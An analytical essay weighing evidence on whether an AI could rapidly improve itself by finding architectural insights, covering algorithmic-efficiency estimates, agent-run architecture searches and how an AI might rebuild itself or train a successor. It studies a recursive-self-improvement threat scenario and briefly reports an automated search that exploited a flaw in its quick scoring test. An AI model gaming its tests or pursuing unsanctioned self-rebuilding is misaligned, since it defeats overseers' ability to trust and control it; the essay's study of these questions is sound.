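Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they usually estimate it as the progress that growth in compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate productivity. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Ho, describes two ways of estimating it. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute over the years, and fit a line to them. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates performance, compute and time across many systems.

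Both methods require knowing how much compute each model used, which companies often keep secret, and both need a test that stays informative for years. The estimates that Ho collected run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and some fits are far more extreme. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, did about as well and used perhaps a fifth of the compute. Extending that trend for a year would give a gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million-fold. The statistical approach also tends to assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make one of Ho's own estimates of the growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

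Ho then pointed out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, do not have very different designs. Yet if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Either the 10-fold estimate is wrong, or much of the improvement it measures comes from something other than new algorithms.

### How the gains divide among ideas

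Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, put back older versions of its components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes had reduced the compute needed by less than 2-fold. The gains also overlapped: all the changes together, including the switch to the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Multiplying published gains together is therefore likely to overstate the total.

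Next they compared transformers of many sizes with LSTMs, the leading earlier design, which reads a text in order and carries a running memory along. The largest of these models had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which is tiny by current standards. No model can remove all of the loss, because text is never fully predictable. The researchers set the unavoidable part at 1.9 and fitted the rest to a power law:

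loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

Here *C* is training compute and *A* is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. With ten times more compute, the avoidable loss falls by about 19 per cent for a transformer but only 14 per cent for an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. In the experiments it grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating these trends gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and much more at 2023 levels.

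The other change that depended on scale was a correction to how developers divide training compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that the amount of data should grow as fast as the model. The early transformers in the reconstruction follow the 2020 advice, and the totals at 2023 scale are as follows.

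| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

This falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better ways of splitting text into units and many small ideas might make up the difference.

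The totals rest on an extrapolation that Ho, in the Epoch AI article, called heroic because it covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is to the gap between the two exponents. When they fix the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations to its measured value and change the gap by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they don't fix the loss, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent tuning transformers. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain in all these variants, so the ranking of the insights is much more reliable than the estimated size of the gains.

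On this evidence, progress in language models has been very lumpy, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's remark at Jane Street that one or two insights would be enough. But the transformer differed from the insight in Hanson's scenario, because its advantage grew to a factor of hundreds only as developers spent far more on compute over the following six years. A small team with a modest budget would have gained the least from it. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, less than a millionth of the compute assumed for 2023, all algorithmic progress since 2012 may amount to only about a 20-fold gain, less than Moore's law would give over ten years.

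Because of this dependence on scale, efficiency can appear to improve steadily even when nobody has invented anything new. For example, a series of transformers might share the same improved design, with each trained using more compute than the last. Their efficiency would appear to rise by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but would stay at a constant 2-fold when measured against ordinary transformers. The apparent growth comes entirely from applying one old idea on a larger scale.

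### Ideas since the transformer

Mixture-of-experts is the main later candidate for a large architectural insight. A mixture-of-experts model saves compute by using only a few of its many sub-networks for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain at 2-fold and assumed it was the same at every scale. James Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) cites two later estimates, 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup>, with the gain growing with compute in both cases. These two estimates differ widely, but either would make the insight much larger. Replacing 2-fold with 7-fold in the reconstruction above would raise the share of progress due to mixture-of-experts from about 9 per cent to 21 per cent and lower the transformer's share to 63 per cent.

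Reasoning models are another candidate. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to work through a problem at length before replying. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the early ones were worth roughly a 10-fold increase in training compute on science and mathematics tests, though they cost more to run. Tillman thinks this kind of training has probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. It changes how a system learns and thinks, so it comes close to an architectural insight. But Beren Millidge notes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that models first had to become good enough to get some answers right without this training, since otherwise there would be nothing to reward.

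Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find small gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes find gains of about 2-fold, and occasionally find very large ones of about 10-fold. On a logarithmic scale, one gain of each size would account for roughly 3, 11 and 35 per cent of a 700-fold total. Byrnes, who quotes the passage in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that some of these gains are not new ideas about learning. If a company buys more chips, finds that they work together less efficiently, and then writes software to restore the old efficiency, it may count the repair as algorithmic progress when outsiders would see only more compute. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, total less than 10-fold. Amodei knows far more than Byrnes about what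 companies have found, but he did not say how he counted the gains.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026 by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han, supports Byrnes for small models. They trained models using combinations of a typical public model recipe and a typical public data collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave only about a 15-fold gain, rather than the 44-fold gain expected if the two multiplied. The largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, so the experiment would miss gains that appear only at larger scales.

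Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable, because big training runs tend to break down in ways that small ones don't. This limits every figure in this section, since a change that prevents a huge training run from failing might be very valuable yet save no compute in a small test. They also note that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which their experiment left out.

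Methods seem to have begun to matter more. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* contrasts the way developers mostly scaled up models and data from 2022 to 2024 with more recent changes, such as DeepSeek's new form of attention and Muon, a new way to adjust a network's parameters during training. Both are useful, but nobody has shown that either compares with the transformer.

### What human discoveries can say about an AI's

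*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes a similar pattern. It says that "paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart", giving the transformer and mixture-of-experts as examples, and that in between, people mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It argues that AI can therefore speed up research without having great ideas, since it is already very good at this routine work. The remark carries some weight because Favaro and Clark can see unpublished results, and they did not describe a run of secret breakthroughs. They also accept that if progress stalls, restarting it might take a new architecture.

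Large insights in AI have come years apart, but this scenario lasts only weeks. If all the world's researchers together find one large idea every four years, an AI would have to be about 200 times as productive as the whole field to find one a week. That may be possible for software that runs fast and in many copies, but it is far more than a modest edge over the other teams.

The human record may be a poor guide to what an AI could discover, though, because it contains only the ideas that people were able to find. The time they took to find the last algorithm doesn't determine whether a much better one exists. An AI might notice things that people overlook, but The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reported in 2026 that, according to Clark, no AI had yet produced a shift like the transformer.

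Tillman, at Forethought, argues that the importance of scale makes the past less informative in both directions. If the big gains needed growing compute, an AI working with a fixed amount should progress more slowly than the historical average suggests. But each new level of compute may also make previously useless ideas useful, and there is little reason to assume that the next batch will resemble the last. He therefore treats the historical pattern as only weak evidence that forecasts based on past algorithmic progress are invalid.

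In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues make the compute limit precise with a deliberately extreme model. Capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help until *A* reaches *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*<sup>2</sup> until someone adds compute. But they also suggest that growing budgets may have led researchers to ideas that work best at large scale. An AI with a fixed budget would have good reason to look for ideas that make small training runs more effective, which few people at the leading companies have had much reason to do.

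Byrnes argues that if about eight years of work on the transformer's core algorithm yielded less than a 10-fold gain, then people get close to the limit of a new approach quickly, without a long series of small improvements after the first big idea. He expects some future design to replace language models, and he takes their history as modest evidence that the jump would be sudden. This reverses Hanson's argument by treating the small size of later improvements as a reason to fear the first one. Byrnes himself doesn't consider the analogy very strong. It also gives no evidence about how often such designs appear, so it supports the one-step version of the scenario more than the repeated one.

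An AI would also have to recognise a large insight when it found one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose benefits grow with scale can look modest in a small test, and some ideas might even make small models worse. Kaplan's mistaken recommendation stood for two years, partly because the error made little difference until training runs became very large and partly because finding it required many expensive runs. An AI limited to small experiments might test an idea as important as the transformer and discard it.

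## How AI systems search for better architectures

The second condition of Hanson's scenario is that an AI can find architectural insights better than all rival teams combined. In 2011 this was pure speculation. Since 2025, several groups have had language models propose new designs, train small versions of them and use the results to choose what to try next, so there is now some evidence of how good AI systems are at finding such insights.

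### The search loop

Researchers have automated parts of architecture design for years. In older methods, people listed the options, such as the number of layers, and a program searched through them. An agent built on a language model edits the source code instead, so it can try designs that nobody listed.

1. An agent reads the record of earlier trials and proposes one change, with a reason to expect that it will help.
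2. Other agents check the mathematics and look for earlier work on the same idea. Simple systems skip this step.
3. An agent writes the code.
4. The system trains a small model with the new design on a fixed budget.
5. It scores the trained model on text or questions that were not in the training data.
6. If the score beats the best so far, the new design becomes the starting point for the next round. Otherwise the system discards it.
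7. After many rounds, someone trains the winner at a larger scale to see whether the gain survives.

The best-known simple system is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. A single agent edits a script that trains a small transformer and keeps each change that lowers the error on unseen text. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system from 2025, ASI-ARCH, which divided the work among agents acting as researcher, engineer and analyst. Its developers reported that it made more discoveries as they used more compute. This suggests that more compute may produce more insights, but the number of discoveries doesn't measure their size.

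### Sixteen agents improve a design

ASI-ARCH and Liu et al. both worked on linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each new word with every earlier one, so the work per word grows with the length of the text. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, which takes less computation but loses details. Designers have to decide what the memory holds, how to correct it and how to read from it.

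In October 2026, Liu and colleagues had 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra try to improve on Gated DeltaNet-2, a linear-attention design from earlier that year. The copies ran in a harness, which is the code, tools and instructions that let a model act as an agent. Each copy received a profile of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or computer cache management. Each kept private notes and could read a shared record of proposals and results.

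The budget was 80 iterations, so the system had to ration turns. It gave the next turn to the agent with the highest sum of two terms: its average recent reward, and a bonus that grew if it had had few turns lately. An agent earned a reward only if its design beat the best one known when its turn began. The score for each design, which Liu and colleagues call utility, was

*U* = ⅓ (Δ*L*/*s<sub>L</sub>* + Δ*Q*/*s<sub>Q</sub>* + Δ*R*/*s<sub>R</sub>*)

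Here Δ*L* is the reduction in loss compared with Gated DeltaNet-2, Δ*Q* is the gain on common-sense questions, and Δ*R* is the gain on a test of retrieving facts from a long text. Each *s* is a scale based on how much that measure varied in preliminary experiments. Gated DeltaNet-2 is the baseline, so its utility is zero.

Every candidate had about 150 million parameters and the same training budget of 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Of the 80 iterations, 63 produced a trained and scored model. The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, appeared at iteration 68 with a utility of 1.04. It adds a vector to the baseline's matrix memory. The matrix's output depends on the model's query, while the vector supplies the same background information for every query. When the memory makes a wrong prediction, the design corrects the vector first, then updates the matrix to fit the remaining error.

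Liu and colleagues then trained 1.3-billion-parameter versions of the winner and its rivals. Perplexity, in the table below, measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. WikiText and LAMBADA are standard collections of text.

| Measure | Baseline, 150 million | New design, 150 million | Baseline, 1.3 billion | New design, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
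| LAMBADA perplexity | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Retrieval, artificial texts | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| Retrieval, real texts | – | – | 32.5% | 33.4% |

The agents found a slightly better design. At the larger scale, both perplexities fell by less than 2 per cent, compared with 3 and 4 per cent at the smaller one, and the gain in artificial retrieval shrank from 4 points to less than half a point. On common-sense questions, the winner beat its best rival, an older design that scored 53.9 per cent, by 0.6 points. Its gain over the baseline was larger because the baseline did badly on those questions. The published settings list only one random seed, so luck could account for some of these differences.

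Liu and colleagues didn't estimate how much compute the gain would save. If the power law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to transformers applied here, the lower loss at 150 million parameters would correspond to very roughly a 1.5-fold saving in compute. That is in the range of the small and medium gains that Amodei said companies find regularly, and far smaller than the transformer's gain.

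The search score was also misleading. During the search, the winner raised retrieval from 28.9 to 50.0 per cent, and the published figures imply that this supplied about three-quarters of its utility. To save time, the search used a quick test that gave the model the first piece of each answer and then supplied the correct text after each prediction. The full test made the model write the whole answer itself. On the simplest retrieval task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens (word pieces), the new design raised the quick score from 25 to 98 per cent, but the full score fell from 19 to 1 per cent. The weakness disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters, where the design scored almost 100 per cent on this task. But nobody could have known that from the search, and a faster search would also exploit such a flaw in the test sooner.

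### How much the organisation helped

Liu and colleagues repeated the search with one feature removed at a time to see which ones mattered. The best utility fell from 1.04 to 0.76 when the agents took turns, to 0.56 when they lost their private memories between turns, and to 0.54 without the profiles. The search without profiles stopped improving after iteration 22. This suggests that copies of one model tend to have the same ideas unless something makes them think differently, which would be a handicap for an AI whose main advantage was that it could copy itself.

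These comparisons are weak evidence, though, because they appear to rest on one run of each arrangement. When agents tried to improve on an earlier candidate, they succeeded more often when they took turns (15 of 46 attempts) than in the full system (9 of 41). The full system's advantage was its single best design, which one lucky proposal could have produced.

The winning architecture developed in steps that look like ordinary good research. An agent with a linear-attention profile added the vector, building on a published precedent. A second agent had the model learn a reference point that determined what the vector represented. A third, with a background in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections. The next version corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved prediction but hurt the other two scores, so a fourth agent reversed the order. This fits the lore Hanson reported,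 that new architectures mostly rearrange old concepts.

### Separating architecture from tuning

An agent that improves a model's score over a hundred trials may have done so only by adjusting hyperparameters, without changing the architecture. Hyperparameters are training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters.

In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) extended autoresearch to separate the two. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could change both the architecture and the hyperparameters. A second could change only the hyperparameters. A third method picked architectures at random from a fixed menu and kept the default hyperparameters. Each run had about 100 trials, and each trial trained a model of about 8.6 million parameters for five minutes. Wijaya ran 3,106 trials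 in total.

On English text, the agent that could change both the architecture and the hyperparameters reduced the error from 1.153 to 1.123 bits per byte, or by 2.6 per cent. Architecture accounted for 81 per cent of this improvement and hyperparameter tuning for 19 per cent. On SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, the agent restricted to hyperparameters did better, reaching an error of 0.581 compared with 0.586 for the agent that could also change the architecture. Wijaya suggests that the default design was already nearly ideal for such simple data, so trying other designs wasted the budget. On protein sequences, the differences were too small to interpret.

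The comparison with random choice matters more for Hanson's scenario. The agent searched molecular designs more efficiently than random choice did, but on English text its advantage was not statistically significant. With only three to five runs per method, a real advantage could easily have gone undetected, but an AI about to out-search the world ought to beat random choice by a wide margin.

The useful changes were also ones that language-model developers already used, such as gated layers and grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing data between parts of the attention mechanism. However, all 41 changes that Wijaya tested worked on all three kinds of data with less than 1 per cent loss of performance. So these agents do find general improvements, though the improvements are small and already known.

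### Ten weeks with one agent

The studies above involved short searches, and an agent might do better if it could build on its own results for longer. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent about ten weeks and 2,400 hours on graphics processors (GPUs). The agent ran roughly 100 experiments on an unusual image-recognition model, in which attention compares the network's features rather than regions of the image. The researchers chose this design partly because standard published recipes would help only a little.

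On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, accuracy rose from 69.7 to 96.6 per cent. The agent's first idea, adding a feedforward layer to each attention block, brought 21.4 of those 26.9 points. Practically every transformer has such layers, so the agent was mostly repairing a weak starting point. The model also grew from 1.7 million to about 6 million parameters over the first phase. Progress nearly stopped after 13 experiments. Only 6 of the next 29 ideas helped, by an average of 0.17 points.

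The agent started making progress again when the researchers gave it access to published papers, authorised it to change the code and asked it for new mechanisms. The share of experiments that changed code, and not just settings, rose from 5 to 76 per cent with the same underlying model. The researchers made all three changes at once, so it isn't clear which mattered. Later, on ImageNet, a much harder collection of images, only 2 of 18 ideas helped, and accuracy rose from 77.65 to 77.91 per cent.

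Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of the agent's caution to the keep-or-discard rule. A search that accepts a change only if it helps immediately can't combine two changes that each fail alone, and it never returns to an abandoned branch. Such a search suits small refinements much better than architectural insights, which may need several new parts in place before any of them is useful. The agent was cautious even when the rules allowed bolder changes. After a bold idea failed, it proposed small changes for several turns. In its notes on ImageNet, it repeatedly recommended moving to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but its next experiment was another variation on the current one.

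A better harness could fix some of this. Liu and colleagues' agents could already build on any earlier design, including failed ones. But people still supplied the problem and the scoring, and stepped in when things went wrong. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions, including the initial brief and the decision to stop. They also spent an hour or two a day watching for breakdowns.

### Why small trials are a problem

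All these searches rely on small trials because large ones cost too much. Wijaya paid about $250 for all 3,106 trials. Each candidate in the linear-attention search needed about half a day on one high-end chip, assuming a typical running speed. One training run at 1.3 billion parameters took nearly 50 times as much compute as one candidate, or about three-quarters of what the agents used to train all 63. Outside estimates put the compute behind GPT-4, released in 2023, at almost 30,000 times that of the 1.3-billion-parameter run.

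A small trial is useful only if it ranks designs in roughly the order that a large one would. Wijaya trained 20 designs for both five minutes and two hours, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.54. If the quality of designs follows a bell curve, choosing the best of 100 with a test that accurate does only about as well as choosing the best of seven or eight with a perfect test. Twenty designs are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Two hours is also only 24 times as long as five minutes, and the gap between a small trial and a leading company's training run is far wider.

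Some findings reverse when the dataset and model change. Safdar and Saadeldin report that the agent gained 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 by turning off Mixup, a technique that blends training images together. On a harder dataset and with a model about four times as large, turning Mixup back on gained 0.77 points. The agent had carried its old settings over and didn't check them until a person told it to. Human researchers missed the Chinchilla correction for two years because of the same difficulty.

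### What the laboratories report

The leading companies have stronger models and far more compute than these groups, but they choose what to publish. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the same code for training a small AI without breaking its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 managed about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and that it doesn't apply to real training runs. The task also has a fixed goal and a quick, reliable score, unlike the search for an architecture whose benefits appear only at large scale.

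Anthropic also tested models' research judgement. Its researchers took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had gone in an unproductive direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with what the person had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the person's next move had been a strong one, the models won only about 20 per cent. This last result seems more relevant here, because an AI has to beat researchers at their best to search better than the rest of the field.

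Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. This is the most impressive result of the group, but the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which was also the obstacle for the architecture searches.

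AI's effect on Anthropic's overall progress looks smaller the more directly one measures it. By Anthropic's figures, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that AI multiplied their output by about four. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that its AI research was significantly faster with AI help, but not yet twice as fast. The last figure is the relevant one for the scenario. Staff surveys deserve especially little weight. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was low, and found that the survey in it provided little evidence either way. METR added that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating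 all of it.

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a regular measure of automation. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, at which an AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The figure was for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

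This is a very fast change, but the measure has weaknesses. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out, and had another copy of Claude assign the levels. The share of tasks also doesn't measure the share of progress, since choosing a research direction may count as one task among thousands. OpenAI has its own targets. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. Such goals are evidence of what a company is trying to do, but they don't show how well its systems can search.

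*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the available evidence isn't enough to forecast automated AI research, and that almost all of that evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic's new measure is a slight improvement, but outsiders still can't check it.

### Whether more agents produce more insight

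One objection to the scenario is that insight is serial. A researcher often can't frame the next idea until the last experiment is finished, so a thousand copies of an AI might mostly wait for one another. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a fraction *f* of the work can't be accelerated and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

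If 5 per cent of the work cannot be sped up, the whole can never go more than 20 times faster. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, training and waiting for machines took about 90 per cent of the ten weeks. By this formula, an agent that thought infinitely fast would have finished only about 10 per cent sooner. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck in the same way once Claude was writing so much of the code.

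A related argument, the novelty bottleneck, concerns decisions too new for the AI to make well. If people have to make a fixed share of the decisions in a project, human effort grows in proportion to the project's size, however fast the AI does the rest. A better AI reduces that share, but people still limit the pace until the share reaches zero. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, since people played a part in all the work it measured, but they can't show whether the share will stop at some floor or keep shrinking.

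The serial objection is weaker than it sounds for small experiments. The winning linear-attention design came from a chain of about five steps, which takes less than three days at half a day of training per step. The objection is much stronger for insights that appear only in large models. Leading companies' training runs often last months, so five in a row would take a year or more. Hanson's timeline of a few weeks therefore requires either insights that an AI can recognise in small trials or an AI that can predict the results of large training runs without doing them.

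Parallel search helps when ideas vary in quality, and how much it helps depends on how that quality is distributed. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so trying a hundred times as many ideas improves the best one only a little. If quality has a heavy tail, with a few ideas far better than the rest, the best idea found improves much faster with the number tried. In one standard heavy-tailed distribution, the number of ideas above a given value falls with the square of that value, and a hundred times as many trials yield a best idea about ten times as valuable. The history of the transformer suggests a heavy tail. However, both calculations assume that the ideas are independent, and copies of a single model may keep proposing the same ones.

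### The human record

Another objection is that people have made every major architectural advance. That was a fair description at the end of 2025, and the 2026 experiments don't change that. Context-First DeltaNet modestly improves on designs developed by people, and most of the other agents' successes were rediscoveries.

The record is weak evidence about future advances, though. People made the earlier ones when no machine could compete, and capable research agents have existed for perhaps a year. Large insights are also rare. If they arrive at random, about once every four years for the entire field, a machine as productive as all the world's researchers together would have a 78 per cent chance of finding none in its first year. The lack of an AI-made advance as large as the transformer is therefore evidence that no machine is far better than the whole field, but only slight evidence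 that none is as good.

### Out-searching everyone else

The scenario requires one AI to search better than all other teams combined, and those teams have AI too. Suppose a company would do a fraction *s* of the world's AI research without any AI help. Its AI multiplies its output by *m*, and rivals' systems multiply theirs by *r*. The company out-searches the rest only if

*m*/*r* > (1 − *s*)/*s*

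To match the rest of the field, a company that does a fifth of the research would need an AI that helps it four times as much as its rivals' AI helps them. A company that does a tenth would need one that helps nine times as much. Anthropic put its own multiplier below two in August 2026, and its main competitors also use strong models, so the ratio of any leading company's multiplier to its rivals' is probably close to one. Outsiders can also pay to use much of this ability. For example, Liu and colleagues, who work at two universities and LinkedIn, ran their whole search on an OpenAI model. On present evidence, no AI is close to out-searching the rest of the field.

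The ratio could change abruptly if one company's AI learned to work without people while its rivals' AIs still needed them, because that company's multiplier would no longer depend on how many researchers it employed. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months shows how quickly the human share can shrink. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. Such an AI would only have matched what its developers can already do. To meet Hanson's condition, it would still have to beat several rivals whose systems might be only months behind.

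## What an AI must rebuild to use an insight

In Hanson's scenario, the AI restructures itself every time it finds an insight, and the whole process of self-improvement takes a few weeks. Restructuring a present-day system could mean anything from editing a page of notes to training a new model for months. An AI agent consists of a model and the harness around it, and the model comes from an architecture, a training recipe and a lot of data. How quickly an AI could use an insight depends on which of these parts the insight changes.

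### The layers that can change

Zhang and colleagues sort self-improving systems by whether they modify prompts, stored memories and skills, weights (a model's parameters) or harness code. Hanson's scenario also involves two deeper layers, the training recipe and the architecture. The times in this table are rough estimates for a large model.

| Layer | What survives the change | What the system must relearn | Time |
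|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and memory | Everything else | Nothing | Seconds to minutes |
| Harness | The model and its knowledge | Very little | Minutes to write, hours to test |
| Weights | The architecture and most knowledge | The new skill, and any old skill that the change damages | Hours to weeks |
| Training recipe | The architecture and usually the data | Nearly everything, if training starts again | Weeks to months |
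| Architecture | Data, code, notes and perhaps some weights | Nearly everything, unless someone transfers it | Weeks to months, plus trials |

Changing an AI's memory takes few resources and can help a lot. Reflexion, a method from 2023, has a model write a short account of each failure and read it before the next similar task. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, this raised the best score on a programming test from 80 to 91 per cent without changing the model. But the improvement disappears if someone deletes the notes.

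Changing the weights is more lasting but takes more computation. SEAL, a system from MIT, lets a model write its own study material and learn from the results which kinds work. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) reports that two rounds of this raised accuracy on newly taught facts from 32.7 to 47.0 per cent. Each attempt required a separate training run and a full test, and repeated changes to the weights can make a model forget what it knew. SEAL's developers recommend keeping most facts in an external memory.

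Improvements to the training process help only models trained afterwards, not the model that finds them. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that runs on the company's Gemini models, sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by about 1 per cent.

### Why a new architecture usually means a successor

Training adjusts each weight to work with all the others in one particular architecture. In a different architecture, the same weights would mostly produce nonsense, so developers normally start a new architecture from random weights and train it in full. This produces a second system, and the first can keep running.

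The AI in Hanson's version starts with almost no content, so it would lose little by rebuilding itself early on. A language model, however, learned how to do research from the same training that gave it its knowledge, so its successor can't search for the next insight until it has been through comparable training. Very small models are quick and cheap to retrain, but they are useless as researchers.

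A good enough insight would shorten the retraining needed to use it. Suppose the old model took 100 days to train and the new design learns *k* times as efficiently. On the same machines, the successor would match the old model in 100/*k* days, which is about a month for a 3-fold gain and a week for a 14-fold gain. It would then have to train for longer to surpass the old model.

The AI would also need access to computing hardware. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4-fold a year. If an AI could use only as much compute as its own training had taken, then a year later it would have about a quarter of what the largest run was using. It would need better and better designs just to make up for that.

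### Carrying knowledge across

The successor doesn't have to learn everything from raw data. In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate an old one. Given a piece of text, the old model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the new model learns to match these probabilities. This teaches the new model more per word than ordinary text does, because ordinary text shows only which word came next.

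Developers can also copy weights where the two designs overlap. To turn an ordinary transformer into a mixture-of-experts model, for example, they can copy one of its sub-networks several times, then train the model further so that the copies diverge. In 2024, Aviv Bick and colleagues converted a transformer called Phi-1.5 to Mamba, a design that doesn't use attention. They copied some weights and trained the new parts to imitate the old ones. This took 3 billion tokens, 2 per cent of the 150 billion Microsoft had used to train Phi-1.5, but the new model did somewhat worse.

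So a change of architecture need not always require a full training run, and any estimate that assumes one probably understates the speed of progress. But copying works best when the designs are similar, and a radical insight might leave few weights worth copying. A student that only imitates its teacher also learns the teacher's mistakes and doesn't surpass it. Repeating the process also risks what Zhang and colleagues describe as model collapse, in which each generation trains on the previous one's output, so the data become less varied and rare knowledge gradually disappears. The successor therefore still needs fresh data or reliable tests to benefit from being better at learning.

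### Rewriting only on proof

The most rigorous design for a self-rewriting system avoids trial and error altogether. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment, and its goal. The goal is to maximise expected future reward:

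*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*]

Here *s* is the state of the machine, including its code, *Env* is the state of the environment, *r* is the reward at each step, *t* is the present time and *T* is the end of the machine's life. The program switches to new code when it proves that switching now gives a higher *u* than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of searching longer for a better change, so the machine can't get stuck by taking the first small gain it finds.

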